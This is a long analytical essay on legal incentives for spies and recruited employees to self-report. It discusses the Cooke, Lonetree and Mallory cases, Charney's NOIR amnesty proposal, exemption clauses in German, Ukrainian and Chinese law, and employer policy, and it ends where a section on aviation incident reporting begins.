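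On May 7 Cooke signed a seventeen-page statement that largely cleared him. OSI wanted to check it with a polygraph. Cooke feared the command would use any misreading against him, and asked to leave the Air Force before taking the test. The next day Teagarden and OSI officials agreed by telephone that if he passed, the command would recommend an honourable discharge. Teagarden thought they were discussing a test of the seventeen pages, but the OSI officials thought the offer also covered anything else Cooke might reveal.

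Hoffman explained the offer to Cooke on the morning of May 9. For the first forty minutes he treated the polygraph as a test of Cooke's existing statement, and advised him not to take it if he had not been truthful. Then he said that the offer would hold even if Cooke had been deeply involved in espionage for years, provided he told everything and passed. Cooke found this incredible and asked why he had not understood it from the written outline in front of him. He refused the test. The agents finally read him his rights, and the Air Force assigned him a lawyer, Captain Francis Pedrotty.

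Pedrotty soon realised that his client had much more to tell, and he wanted the agreement in writing. That afternoon he and Hoffman telephoned Teagarden. The participants later gave sharply different accounts of the call. The trial judge found that, whatever Teagarden had intended, he told them Cooke would be discharged and not prosecuted if he disclosed everything and passed a polygraph. Teagarden declined to authorise a signed document and grew impatient. Cooke began to talk that evening and admitted that he had given sensitive papers to the Soviets.

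Over the following weeks Cooke kept his side of the bargain while the command prepared to deny that one existed:

| 1981 | Cooke and the investigators | The command |
|---|---|---|
| May 10 | Cooke continues to talk | Ellis tells the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that he intends to prosecute |
| May 13 | OSI sends the command the exact terms of the deal | Does not reply |
| May 17 | Cooke signs a full written statement | Does not object |
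| May 20–22 | Cooke takes the polygraph, and the examiners conclude that he has told the truth | Ellis and Teagarden know of the test and let it go ahead |
| Late May | OSI arranges to release him on leave | Asserts that he failed, and orders him back to Kansas for a psychiatric evaluation |
| June 8 | – | Teagarden first tells someone outside the command that it never made the deal |

Senior Air Force lawyers spent part of this time looking for a way to prosecute despite the agreement. On May 13, Justice Department officials told them they could not prosecute unless Cooke stopped cooperating or failed the test. A paper prepared for a May 19 meeting, which Teagarden attended, described the agreement and stated that everyone involved thought the Air Force should honour it.

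The Air Force charged Cooke anyway. In September the trial judge, Lieutenant Colonel David Orser, refused to dismiss the case. He found that Ellis had never promised immunity or authorised anyone else to promise it, and he held that a commander's silence could not make up for that. But he noted that because an invalid promise had induced the May 17 confession, prosecutors could not use it or, in general, evidence they had obtained from it.

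The Court of Military Appeals overruled him by two votes to one and ordered him to dismiss the charges. Fletcher based his opinion on due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal treatment. Teagarden had offered more than his commander had authorised. Both men then had repeated notice of what Cooke believed, but they kept accepting his disclosures without correcting him. An accused person, Fletcher wrote, "need not gamble on the integrity of prosecutorial authorities". Excluding the confession would not have helped Cooke, because the missing warnings already made it inadmissible, and the command could hardly give back what it had learned. The court therefore took away the command's right to prosecute.

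Everett, in his concurrence in *Cooke v. Orser*, agreed with all this but thought that the ordinary rules on immunity were enough to decide the case. Ellis had made Teagarden his legal spokesman and had personally discussed a discharge for Cooke with him. A discharge would have ended the military's power to try Cooke, so it amounted to immunity. Everett also thought that Ellis had ratified the promise, or adopted it after the fact, by staying silent when he had a duty to speak. On May 26 Ellis had even sent a message claiming that Cooke had "abrogated any agreement which may have existed" by holding some things back. Everett warned that if suspects and their lawyers could not rely on a promise like Teagarden's, "lips will remain sealed" when disclosure mattered most to national security.

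In his dissent, Cook argued that only the convening authority can grant immunity, and that he must do so knowingly. Ellis had meant to prosecute from the start, and confusion among his subordinates, Cook wrote, "cannot create something that was never there". The objection is serious because the majority's approach allows a careless lawyer to free a spy whom the commander wants to try. But if the promise had not bound the command, Cooke would have suffered for Teagarden's carelessness, which he had much less chance of discovering than Ellis did. Pedrotty had asked for the terms in writing, as a good lawyer should.

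The ruling protected Cooke only from a court-martial. Fletcher and Everett left open whether civilian prosecutors could still charge him in federal court. Cooke confessed only after OSI had detained him, so his confession was not a self-report.

### A promise of confidence in Vienna

Sergeant Clayton Lonetree came forward before anyone suspected him. As Sentelle recounts in *United States v. Lonetree* (1992), Lonetree was a Marine guarding the US embassy in Moscow when he met Violetta Seina, a Soviet agent, in a subway station and began an affair with her. He later passed confidential information to another agent, whom he knew as Uncle Sasha. The Marine Corps, unaware of this, transferred him to the embassy in Vienna, where he kept up his Soviet contacts through a man called George. According to Byrne's lower court opinion in *United States v. Lonetree* (1990), Lonetree gave the Soviets the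 names, addresses and photographs of covert American agents, and floor plans of both embassies.

On December 14, 1986, Lonetree approached an American intelligence officer at the Vienna embassy, identified in court records as Big John, and said that he had become "deeply involved" with Soviet agents. Big John's subordinate, Little John, met Lonetree several times over the next ten days and, to gain his trust, told him that his information "would be held in confidence". The two officers then shared it with the Naval Investigative Service, whose agents took over the questioning on December 24. Both intelligence officers later testified against Lonetree.

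Little John promised less than Teagarden had. He told Lonetree repeatedly that someone else would decide whether to bring charges, so Lonetree had no promise of immunity to enforce. At most he could argue that the government should not use what he had said in confidence.

A court-martial found him guilty of espionage, conspiracy and other offences, and sentenced him to thirty years. The convening authority reduced the sentence by five years in exchange for his help assessing the damage.

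On appeal, Lonetree argued that the false promise made his confession involuntary. Military law excludes statements obtained through "unlawful inducement", and the court had applied that rule to broken promises before. In one case, a senior sailor assured a seaman that he would not "get in trouble" for saying where some drugs were hidden, and the court threw out the seaman's statements.

Sentelle's majority held that the rule covers only a promise from someone acting as law enforcement or someone who outranks the person confessing, and Little John was neither. The two officers had not detained Lonetree, and they had made clear that they did not represent his command or the police. Lonetree agreed to each meeting and even cancelled one. The majority therefore found his confession legally voluntary. It also ruled that the officers had no duty to warn him of his rights, because they were assessing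 damage for their own purposes and naval investigators did not learn of the conversations for more than a week.

This distinction makes sense as a way to protect suspects from people with power over them, but it is awkward for a government that wants spies to come forward. A frightened spy would probably rather talk to an intelligence officer than to a policeman or a commander. Under this rule, an intelligence officer's promise of confidentiality does not keep the confession out of court.

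Two of the five judges in *United States v. Lonetree*, Gierke and Senior Judge Everett, considered Little John's promise an unlawful inducement. But Gierke, in his partial dissent, would still have upheld the conviction. The naval investigators had given Lonetree proper warnings before he confessed again to them, and Gierke thought that second confession was admissible.

Lonetree had more success with a complaint about his lawyers. By his account, his civilian lawyers told him he would win at trial and turned him against his military lawyer, who thought plea negotiations could start at five to ten years. The court set aside his sentence and ordered a hearing on his lawyers' advice or, if that proved impracticable, a new hearing on the sentence. Sentelle noted that his crimes came to light "only by his own voluntary disclosure".

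Cooke avoided a court-martial even though agents had to pick him up, while Lonetree came forward voluntarily and his commander approved a sentence of twenty-five years. The facts of the cases differ, and neither court was trying to set incentives for future spies. Still, a service member who read both opinions would probably decide to say nothing until a lawyer had obtained a promise of no prosecution, preferably in writing and from the convening authority. Waiting is sensible for a suspect, but it delays the government in learning which secrets have been lost.

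### A report that left out the documents

Kevin Mallory had been a covert CIA case officer and spoke fluent Mandarin. He lost his clearance when he left government service in 2012, and by 2017, aged 60, he was a self-employed consultant in Leesburg, Virginia. The *Criminal Complaint* against him (Green, 2017) gives the FBI's account of that spring.

A Chinese recruiter contacted Mallory on a social media site in February and introduced him to a man who claimed to work for the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences. The FBI believed that Chinese intelligence officers used this think tank as cover. Mallory travelled to Shanghai in March and April. He received $10,000 on the first trip and $15,000 on the second, along with a Samsung phone for secret messages.

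Around March he asked former colleagues at a US government agency to put him in touch with a particular department there, but they did not. On April 21 customs officers at Chicago's O'Hare airport searched his luggage and found $16,500 he had not declared. He told them he had been advising a man he knew through his church about preventing bullying. Afterwards he asked one of his former colleagues for help again and got a meeting on May 12. He told an agency employee that he now believed the men in Shanghai worked for Chinese intelligence, and described the phone.

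He did not mention that he had been selling them documents. The FBI later recovered messages from early May in which he explained that he had blacked out a Top Secret marking on one document and arranged a bank account in another name for the payments. He also called the airport search "dicey" and wrote that if the officers had been looking for state secrets and had found his memory card, "we would not be talking today".

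On May 24 Mallory went to a second meeting, expecting the same agency employee, and found FBI agents. He signed a form allowing them to search the phone. He told them several times that he had given the Chinese only two unclassified papers on US policy. Then he showed them how the phone switched to its secure mode, and was surprised to see old messages, because he had thought the phone erased them. In one message he offered to bring "the remainder of the documents" in June. Mallory said he had only been stringing his contact along.

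By early June FBI technicians had recovered more messages and four documents from the phone, and the agency confirmed that three of the documents were classified. The FBI arrested him on June 22 and found a hidden memory card in his house. Two days later he called his family from jail and asked them to look for it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Jury Convicts Former CIA Officer of Espionage* (2018). Store cameras had filmed him scanning classified papers onto a card. At least two documents had reached his Chinese contact. Another that he had prepared to send may have been worse, because it contained details that could identify people who had secretly helped the United States.

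At trial Mallory claimed to have been a triple agent (South China Morning Post, *Ex-CIA officer Kevin Mallory convicted*). The jury found him guilty in June 2018 on four counts, including one for lying in the May 24 interview. The judge later dismissed two counts because prosecutors had not proved that the court was the right venue for them (*Memorandum Opinion*). In May 2019 he received a twenty-year sentence (U.S. Department of Justice, *Former CIA Officer Sentenced to Prison for Espionage*), and he later lost an appeal (WCNC, *Former CIA officer convicted of selling information to China has appeal denied*).

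Green's affidavit records no promise to Mallory, so the courts had none to enforce. If Mallory relied on anything, he probably relied on the phone to delete its messages.

His motive for reporting is less clear. The airport search had alarmed him, and he may have wanted to get an innocent explanation on record before anyone asked for one. But he had first contacted his former colleagues before the search, which could mean that he had half intended to report all along, or that he was looking for something to sell. He was still bargaining over money a week before the May 12 meeting, so his case is a poor example of someone who came forward honestly and went unrewarded.

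Still, Mallory had no good option by May 12. A full confession would have exposed him to a possible life sentence, and nobody had offered him specific terms in return, which some countries set in advance by statute. When Mallory was sentenced, the prosecutor G. Zachary Terwilliger urged former intelligence officers to report suspicious activity to security officials. A former officer who has only received a strange message can easily do that, but Terwilliger offered nothing to one who has already replied with a classified file.

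### A way out for spies

David Charney, a psychiatrist in Alexandria, Virginia, has proposed a standing offer to people in that position. He treated employees of US intelligence agencies for more than a decade, then consulted for the defence of three captured spies. Robert Hanssen and Earl Pitts were FBI agents who had spied for Moscow, and Brian Regan was an Air Force sergeant who had tried to sell documents to China, Iraq and Libya. *The Challenges and a New Solution*, published by NOIR4USA, the non-profit that promotes Charney's ideas, says that he could visit each man for up to two hours a week over the course of a year.

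Charney concluded that people start spying for various reasons but end up in much the same state of mind. In an interview for Stein's *CIA, FBI Traitors Should Be Lured Back* (2019), he described a typical path. A man whose marriage, finances or career has gone wrong feels like a failure and blames his employer. A foreign service offers him money and respect. After the first euphoria, he finds that he cannot stop, because his handlers can blackmail him and his own security office would send him to prison. He carries on and hopes for the best. Charney also says almost all spies are caught because somebody on the other side betrays them, which can take decades.

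The National Office for Intelligence Reconciliation, or NOIR, would give such people somewhere to go. It would operate away from the agencies' headquarters, so that a spy's colleagues would not learn of a visit. Only spies who turned themselves in before the government had identified them could use it. Those who were caught would face the same long sentences as now, or harsher ones.

A spy whom the office accepted would not go to prison. Charney thinks the offer would be useless without this protection, because the prospect of prison would stop almost anyone from coming forward. The spy would instead lose the money made from spying, pay heavy fines, and accept lifelong monitoring of their finances. Some spies might have to move and take a new identity. Every spy would also have to help establish which secrets were lost, a process called *damage assessment*, and might feed false information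 to their former handlers.

Lonetree would have fitted Charney's description well when he walked up to Big John. Cooke would not have qualified, since OSI already had him in custody. Mallory might have qualified on May 12 if he had told the whole truth.

In the earlier model, a handler can demand a great deal from someone who has passed secrets, because *R*, what that person would lose by coming forward, includes a long prison sentence. Charney's offer would reduce *R* while leaving *C*, what the person would lose by being exposed, high. According to NOIR4USA's *Benefits of the NOIR Concept*, the offer would also make handlers suspicious. They would keep asking their sources for reassurance, which would spoil the friendly atmosphere that had made the sources willing to help.

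The office would also take reports from intelligence officers who had done nothing wrong. NOIR4USA gives the example of an officer who doesn't report a foreign service's recruitment attempt because managers might take the attempt as a sign of weakness or send the officer home from a foreign post. Such an officer needs a no-fault promise and perhaps someone independent to report to. An agency could provide both without waiving prison for anyone, and this is probably the easiest part of the proposal to adopt.

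### Objections to Charney's proposal

Three long series of interviews are weak evidence for a claim about spies in general. All three men had already been caught, and none had turned himself in. Each was talking to a member of his own defence team, which may have made him franker but also gave him good reason to present himself as trapped and sorry. A former counterintelligence official, a friend of Charney's, complained anonymously to Stein that the ideas had not been rigorously peer reviewed.

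Charney also studied most of the other publicly reported American cases, though these too mainly involve people who were caught. Frank Figliuzzi, a former FBI counterintelligence chief, told Stein that Hanssen and Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, both had misgivings and stopped spying for a time. Lonetree's case is better evidence because he confessed, and did so without any offer of leniency. These cases make it plausible that some spies want a way out. They give little idea of how many would take one, and researchers cannot survey undiscovered spies.

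Charney could reply that he does not need many spies to come forward. NOIR4USA's *Rationales for the NOIR Concept* compares the office to an insurance policy. One long-serving spy can cost billions of dollars and lead to many deaths, so the office would pay for itself if it ended even one such career early. That argument is strong as long as the offer does not encourage more people to start spying.

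Stein's anonymous official thought that it would, and described how a would-be spy might reason: "Sell secrets. Get rich. If it isn't working, then pull the plug." NOIR4USA concedes that deterrence might weaken somewhat, but answers that anyone caught would still face prison, that those who came forward would still face serious penalties, and that present policy has never stopped new spies from appearing. The last point proves little, because nobody can count the people whom the threat of prison has deterred. Confiscation is a better answer to people who spy for money, if investigators can find the money. But Charney himself says that many spies want revenge or respect, which confiscation would not take away. Competition authorities face a similar trade-off when they offer leniency to members of a price-fixing cartel.

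Other critics object on grounds of justice. "You break the law, you do the time," said Mike Rochford, a retired FBI spy catcher. Kevin Hulbert, a former CIA officer, compared the plan to an amnesty for serial killers who agree to stop. He pointed out that Ames had earned $4 million while causing the deaths of ten CIA sources. NOIR4USA replies that it is offering a trade, not forgiveness. The government can seldom impose the harshest punishment and also get an early end to the spying and a full account of the damage. The United States already makes such trades when it protects mobsters who testify against their bosses.

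That comparison is limited because a mobster's evidence can put more dangerous people in prison, whereas a spy's handlers are usually safe in another country. The families of the sources whom Ames betrayed could reasonably feel that a fine was no punishment at all. Leniency is easier to justify for someone like Lonetree, who came forward after a fairly short time, than for someone who comes forward after twenty years because a defector is about to name him. Charney would treat them alike. Figliuzzi, who supports the idea, thinks it would work best with the "worst of the worst".

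False and partial confessions are a more practical difficulty, and NOIR4USA discusses them less. It promises an agreement "with teeth ensuring real cooperation". Presumably a spy who lied would lose the protection. Mallory's case shows why the office would need such a rule, since his account of May 12 was accurate but left out the crime. The FBI caught him because he handed over a phone that had kept his messages. A more careful spy could confess to a small betrayal, hide a large one, and still receive the government's protection.

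Requiring full disclosure also gives the government a way to back out of an agreement. Ellis's command claimed that Cooke had broken his by holding things back, although every polygraph examiner who considered the question thought he had been truthful. A spy thinking of coming forward would want someone other than the agency to decide whether a confession was complete. The spy would also want to know that the office could bind both military and civilian prosecutors, because Cooke's victory covered only the military ones.

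Charney wants the office to handle its cases quietly, informing oversight bodies but keeping the details classified. This secrecy would protect spies who came in and spare the agencies embarrassment. But it would also prevent other spies from checking whether the office had kept its word, so the people with most reason to distrust the government would have to rely largely on its promise.

NOIR4USA suggests that investigators could hint at the offer to suspects they lack the evidence to prosecute. This would help resolve some stalled cases. But it is hard to reconcile with the rule that only unidentified spies may apply, and a spy who knew of the practice might wait for the hint before coming forward.

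NOIR4USA still describes the office as a "proposed new government entity", and no US agency appears to have adopted the plan.

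## Laws that spare recruited people who come forward

Kevin Mallory had no published terms to read before he went back to his former colleagues, but some countries set out terms for recruited people in their criminal law. Ukraine exempts people from criminal liability if they report an assignment before carrying out any of it. German judges can spare someone who has already worked as an agent, and must do so in some cases where the person was pressured. China may excuse people whom a foreign intelligence service threatened or lured while they were abroad, even if they handed something over. An employer drafting its own promise has to choose a similar cutoff.

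### Germany

Section 98 of Germany's Criminal Code covers work for a foreign power aimed at acquiring or passing on state secrets. Section 99 covers intelligence work against Germany more broadly, even if the information involved is not secret. A person can commit either offence just by declaring a willingness to help, so someone who agrees to a recruiter's request and soon regrets it may already need an amnesty. A Bundestag research note describes an early prosecution for such a declaration, in which the higher regional court in Celle refused to open a trial and the case went on to the Federal Court of Justice.

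Under section 98(2) of the German Criminal Code, in the English translation on the German legal database juris, a court may choose to reduce the penalty or impose none if a person "voluntarily abandons the activity" and tells a government agency everything they know about it. If the foreign power or its intermediary forced the person into the work, "no penalty is incurred under this provision", as long as the person stops voluntarily and "immediately" tells an authority. Section 99(3) applies both rules to the broader offence in section 99.

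"Forced" is a rather strong translation of the German *gedrängt*, which is closer to "pressed" or "pushed". A recruiter can press someone without threatening violence. The wording does not make clear how much pressure is enough, so an engineer whose contact has only hinted at trouble for her parents could not tell whether the rule covers her. A West German version in print in 1961 covered only people whom a foreign body had pressed into the relationship outside West German territory, so lawmakers may have had visitors to East Germany in mind. By 1972 the clause had its present form, without that limit.

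The exemption from punishment covers only sections 98 and 99, and neither section applies when a heavier charge does. Under section 94, a person who gives a foreign power a state secret, and so risks serious harm to Germany's external security, faces at least a year in prison and in the worst cases life. Section 94 has no such exemption for people who come forward. A civil servant who hands over a state secret under threat and confesses the next day therefore has no guarantee of being spared punishment, though one who hands over an internal telephone list might well have one.

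In March 2026, Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2017/541 zur Terrorismusbekämpfung* (2026) raised Germany's ordinary penalty for the broader offence from a fine or up to five years in prison to between six months and ten years. It kept the old range for less serious cases and left the exit clause unchanged. In the model from the first section, the law raised *C*, what a person loses if exposed, without raising *R*, what a person loses by coming forward, for anyone who reports quickly enough to escape penalty.

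The same law created a new offence with no exemption for people who come forward. Under section 87a, a person who carries out an order from a foreign state body by committing an intentional unlawful act in Germany faces up to five years in prison, unless another provision carries a heavier penalty. An engineer who copied files on a foreign agency's orders and then came forward might escape punishment under section 99 but still risk prosecution under section 87a. Her lawyer would argue that section 99 carries the heavier penalty and therefore displaces section 87a altogether. That seems the better reading, but the prospect of being the test case could deter a frightened person from coming forward.

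The German clause also requires the person to report to an authority, which a private employer is not. If a company's lawyers spend three weeks discussing what an employee has told them, she may lose the protection that depends on reporting immediately. She has some choice over which authority to tell, and the domestic intelligence service has some discretion over whether to pass her report to prosecutors. Published judgments are a poor guide to how many people the clause has helped, because a court has no penalty to impose when a report fully satisfies it.

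### Ukraine

Ukrainian law is simpler and stricter. Article 111 of the Criminal Code defines treason to include espionage and helping a foreign state in subversive activities. Under the text parliament adopted in 2022, the basic penalty is twelve to fifteen years in prison. But a Ukrainian citizen escapes criminal liability by voluntarily telling the state authorities about the foreign contact and the assignment before doing anything to carry it out. The exemption applies whether the recruiter used threats or money.

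The clause can protect a citizen who agreed to spy and meant it, but it covers nothing beyond the agreement. The 2022 law also added treason to the crimes for which general amnesties cannot give full release, so a citizen who has carried out the first task now has fewer ways to avoid punishment.

This line is hard to apply when recruiters start with harmless work. Suppose a consultancy commissions an essay based on public sources, pays for it, and then asks for something confidential. The writer could argue that the essay was not part of any criminal assignment and that they reported the real one as soon as they received it. A prosecutor could answer that the essay was the first step. Зайцев and Філіпенко, in *До питання звільнення від кримінальної відповідальності за державну зраду*, studied court decisions applying the clause, identified difficulties and proposed remedies.

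People may also hesitate to report because of who would likely receive the report. KHPG's *The practice of application of Article 111 of the Criminal Code* notes that the Security Service of Ukraine investigates treason, so a citizen who is unsure whether the essay counts might be asking the people who would build the case. *FOREIGN EXPERIENCE OF BRINGING TO CRIMINAL RESPONSIBILITY FOR HIGH TREASON* (2021) compares the Ukrainian and German exemption rules for treason with those of Belarus, Poland and Kazakhstan.

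### China

The Five Eyes agencies accuse Chinese military intelligence of recruiting through fake consultancies, and China offers leniency to its own citizens who are recruited the same way. Under Article 55 of the current Counter-Espionage Law, which took effect on July 1, 2023, anyone who commits espionage and surrenders voluntarily may receive a lighter punishment or none. The article's second paragraph, in the official English text in China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2023), covers people "coerced or induced into joining an espionage organization or hostile organization abroad". They "may be exempted from legal liability" if they confess "in a timely manner" and show repentance. They can go to a Chinese embassy or consulate or, once back in China, to the state security authorities, directly or through their employer.

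German law leaves the punishment of someone who spied for money to a judge's discretion, while someone who spied under pressure may have a right to go unpunished. The Chinese clause treats money and threats alike but gives no right to exemption, because the authorities "may" grant or refuse it. The clause does not cover people recruited inside China, who have only the general rule on surrender.

Under other articles, people can ask for protection if helping counter-espionage work has put them or a close relative in danger. Anyone who retaliates against them can be detained for up to ten days. The authorities confiscate whatever a spy or the spy's relatives received from the foreign service. The Ministry of State Security has promised to protect informants' identities. Global Times (2023) reported that the ministry calls its treatment of people coerced or deceived abroad "education and rescue".

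The ministry has publicised at least two cases in which it let someone go. Global Times' *State security authorities disclose Chinese scholar coerced into espionage* (2024) describes one, involving a senior scientist surnamed Li. While Li was on a research trip abroad, foreign officers met him under the pretext of checking his travel documents. They took him somewhere secluded, accused him of spying and threatened him with life imprisonment. He signed a "voluntary" cooperation agreement and gave them internal research information. They also told him to keep supplying information from China and threatened to report him to the authorities if he refused.

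Li reported himself when he got home. The authorities cleared him of legal liability under the Counter-Espionage Law and protected him in his later work. The officers' last threat would have worked only if Li expected his own government to punish him, and a believable exemption removes that kind of leverage.

The second man, surnamed Zhang, worked on a classified project during his doctorate in China, then went abroad as a postdoctoral researcher. According to Global Times' *Defense industry employee spared from prosecution after voluntarily reporting foreign spy recruitment* (2026), a supposed project manager at an investment consultancy bought him dinners and gifts, praised his talent and signed him up as a paid adviser. The questions gradually moved from academic topics to his earlier research, and he disclosed some internal information. After he joined a defence institute in China, his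 contacts asked about the core components of a piece of equipment. He became suspicious, changed the subject and refused to continue. He later told his employer everything in a routine one-to-one meeting.

The ministry said it took no action against Zhang because he had reported voluntarily, he had not known who the men were while he was abroad, he had broken off contact when he became suspicious, and the information had not caused serious harm. The second paragraph of Article 55 does not include the last condition.

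*Global Times* is a state newspaper, and the ministry chooses which cases to publicise. The ministry has an interest in persuading people that confession is safe, so it is unlikely to publicise anyone who confessed and went to prison. The cases are decent evidence that officials are willing to excuse partial compliance, but they don't show how reliably officials do so. The alternative to confessing is certainly severe. In November 2026 a state-affiliated account reported that a court had sentenced an official surnamed Ma to death for leaking secrets after a foreign service recruited him, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese official sentenced to death for leaking secrets to foreign country* (2026).

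| | Germany | Ukraine | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Agents who stop, with stronger protection for those under pressure | Citizens with an assignment from abroad | People coerced or lured abroad (others may surrender under a general rule) |
| Deadline | "Immediately" for those under pressure, none stated for others | Before the first act | "In a timely manner" |
| Whom to tell | An authority | State authorities | A mission abroad, or state security directly or through the employer |
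| Acts already done | Covered, except for heavier offences such as passing a state secret | Not covered | Can be covered |
| Result | No penalty for those under pressure, otherwise the court decides | No criminal liability | Possible exemption |

### Five tests for a protected report

Together, these clauses suggest five tests for telling a protected report from partial compliance: how soon the person reported, whether anyone coerced them, what they handed over, how complete their account was, and whether they were already close to being discovered. An employer could not copy any of the clauses into a staff handbook unchanged.

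It is hard to decide when a reporting deadline should start to run. The Ukrainian deadline depends on what the person has done, so it can pass before they understand what is happening. It seems fairer to start from when the employee first has good reason to be suspicious, since before then they wouldn't think to report anything. Under that rule, Zhang's deadline would have started to run with the question about components, and he still waited for a routine meeting. None of the three laws specifies a number of days. A company could set one, perhaps two weeks, so that its employees don't have to guess what "prompt" means.

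Coercion makes a wrong act more forgivable, but whoever made the threat can repeat it. An employer might therefore forgive a threatened employee more readily than a paid one and still have more reason to change the threatened employee's access. Pressure also doesn't excuse everything an employee does afterward. In a case the Chinese ministry disclosed in September 2025, a foreign diplomat befriended a ministry official on a posting abroad, and the official later faced blackmail. A court still convicted the official of espionage and imposed a death sentence with a two-year reprieve (Nessuno tocchi Caino's *CHINA* (2025)). Employees may also struggle to prove a threat made by phone, so a promise that required proof would exclude many of the people it was meant for.

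The third test, what the employee handed over, matters most to prosecutors. A German who passed a state secret faces a different charge from one who passed gossip, and the Chinese ministry counted the lack of serious harm in Zhang's favour. But employees often cannot judge harm, because a supplier's name that looks trivial may be the one fact a foreign service lacked. An employer's own promise would be better based on what the employee knew about the information's sensitivity than on how much damage it eventually did.

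A reporter also has to tell the whole story. German law requires them to disclose what they know, and Ukrainian law requires them to disclose both the contact and the task. Mallory described his Chinese contacts accurately but left out the documents, so he would fail this test under either law. Others leave things out because they are frightened, as the intelligence branch chief did when she hid her money transfer. An employer could allow for that by giving people a few days after the first conversation to add to their account without penalty.

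The last test is whether the person came forward because someone was about to catch them. Lonetree passes easily, since nobody suspected him. A student whose case the Chinese ministry publicised in 2024 fails. *Student admits to spying, tricking national security agency* (Yang, 2024) reports that the student had spied because of debts, then pretended to report leads on espionage in the hope of finding out what the authorities knew. Employees usually can't know how far an investigation has got, so the test should depend on what they believed. Someone unaware of a secret inquiry makes the same choice whether they confess a day or a year before it would have reached them.

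An employee deciding whether to come forward can still control only how soon and how fully they report. If a promise to spare them depends mostly on those two things, they have a reason to report right away and leave nothing out.

### One engineer in four situations

An engineer at a US technology company whose parents live abroad might get a message about paid work from a man at a consultancy she has never heard of.

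In the first version, she ignores the message and mentions it to the security team two weeks later. She has done nothing for anyone, so most of the tests do not apply, and she would not need an exemption under any of the three laws. If the company scolded her for the delay, it would probably not hear about the next message.

In the second version, she accepts $400 for an hour-long call about published research and does not declare it. A week later the man asks about an unreleased product. She refuses and reports him the next morning. Her time to report ran from that question, so she reported promptly. Nobody coerced her, and nothing confidential left the company. To pass the completeness test she has to mention the $400, which will embarrass her. Under Ukrainian law she could argue that her assignment was the request about the unreleased product and that she did nothing to carry it out. Zhang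 started in much the same way but went further before he stopped.

Her report could also be useful. In a US case that DW (2026) describes, a man asked his target for open-source information while hinting that his Chinese clients often wanted something more sensitive. The target told law enforcement, and the FBI monitored two later meetings between them in Washington. Investigators said the man had never notified the Justice Department that he was acting as an agent for China.

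In the third version, the man names the street where her mother lives and asks how many of a certain chip the company has ordered. She tells him and reports it the next morning. She reported quickly and fully, and she acted under a threat, but she knowingly gave away a confidential fact. The Ukrainian clause would not cover her. Germany's stronger promise fits her case well if she tells an authority as well as the company and the number is not a state secret. The second paragraph of China's Article 55 would help someone in her position only if the coercion took place abroad, as it did with Li.

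In the fourth version, she has copied design files for seven months, at first because of the threat and later for money. She comes forward a week after the company announces an audit of file transfers. She has given away a great deal, investigators will need weeks to check her account, and the audit makes her motive look doubtful. A German court could still reduce her penalty, unless the files led to a heavier charge, and a Chinese court could give her credit for surrendering. The Ukrainian clause gives her no incentive to come forward.

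| What she did | What the employer could promise | What only a prosecutor could promise |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored the message | No penalty and no adverse note in her file | Nothing, because she has committed no offence |
| Took the paid call | No dismissal for undeclared work if she hands over the fee | No charge for acting on behalf of a foreign government |
| Answered one question under threat | No dismissal and no lawsuit, full pay during any protective access change, a date for reviewing that change, and strict limits on who learns of her report | No charge over the confidential information |
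| Copied files for months | To hear her through her own lawyer and to tell prosecutors that she came forward | A reduced charge or none, in writing, in return for a full account |

The company's promise helps the employee in the third case a good deal, since she may fear losing her job almost as much as a prosecution that might never come. But the company cannot protect her mother, because it has no power to do so in the country that made the threat. Chinese law at least lets people who help China's security services ask for protection for their relatives.

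In the fourth case, the company should probably not promise to keep employing her, and it should be careful about encouraging her to talk. Anything she tells its security team could be passed to prosecutors, and the company's lawyers do not represent her. The most useful first step is to tell her to find her own lawyer, even though that delays finding out what she took.

### Complying first and reporting later

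Critics of Charney's proposal feared that people would spy for gain and confess when it suited them, and the same worry applies to an employer's promise of amnesty. Some countries offer no special release from liability for treason, perhaps because lawmakers fear that people would then expect to go unpunished.

The first section's model can show when such a plan would pay. Let *K* be the money that the employee keeps after confessing, and *q* the chance that someone catches them first. The plan pays only if

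*K* > (1 − *q*)*R* + *qC*

where *R* is again the cost of coming forward and *C* the cost of exposure. Suppose the employee manages to hide $5,000 of the payment, has a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, and would lose the equivalent of $500,000 if that happened. Even if confessing costs nothing, the plan loses $45,000 on average. For someone who means to spy for months, the risk of getting caught is a strong deterrent, however kind the company is to those who confess.

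That deterrent has little effect on someone who plans to answer one question and confess the next day, because *q* is then close to zero. If confessing also carries no penalty, the employee profits by keeping any of the money. An employer therefore has to recover the whole payment and impose a modest penalty, such as a formal warning, for knowingly giving away confidential information. It could also limit the offer to once per person.

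Confiscation does not work against threats. The engineer in the third version answered to keep her mother safe, and no one can confiscate that safety. A promise of forgiveness could lead a few frightened people to answer, and the company cannot recall the information afterwards. The remedy is to make reporting the threat before answering clearly the better choice. An employee who reports first could get immediate help with what to say to the caller and a guarantee that nothing will go on her record. One who answers first would keep her job but face a review.

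Ukraine's rule meets the objection more directly, because nobody can comply first and still qualify. But a recruiter can exploit it by getting one small act out of the target as early as possible, then pointing out that the target no longer qualifies. Recruiters who open with easy paid work are already well placed to do this. If the treatment gets worse in small steps instead, the target always has some reason to confess.

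The published Chinese cases cannot show how often people abuse such offers, because a man who had planned all along to take the consultancy's money and then report it would have told his employer much the same story as Zhang.

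## Confidential incident reporting in aviation and hospitals

Pilots and nurses also risk a great deal when they admit mistakes their employers need to know about. A pilot who descends too low may lose a licence, and a nurse who gives the wrong dose may face a disciplinary hearing or a lawsuit. Since the late 1960s, US aviation authorities have offered some protection to people who report such mistakes, and several health systems have followed. The aviation rules specify details that the espionage laws leave vague, such as how many days a person has to report. They have drawn more than two million reports, which provide at least some evidence of how people respond.

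### A warning that stayed inside one airline

On December 1, 1974, high winds stopped landings at Washington National Airport, and TWA Flight 514 diverted to Dulles. About 44 nautical miles out, a controller cleared the Boeing 727 for its approach without giving a minimum altitude. The captain took this to mean that he could descend at once to 1,800 feet, which was safe only much closer to the airport. The aircraft hit Mount Weather, Virginia, 25 nautical miles short of Dulles, killing all 92 people on board.

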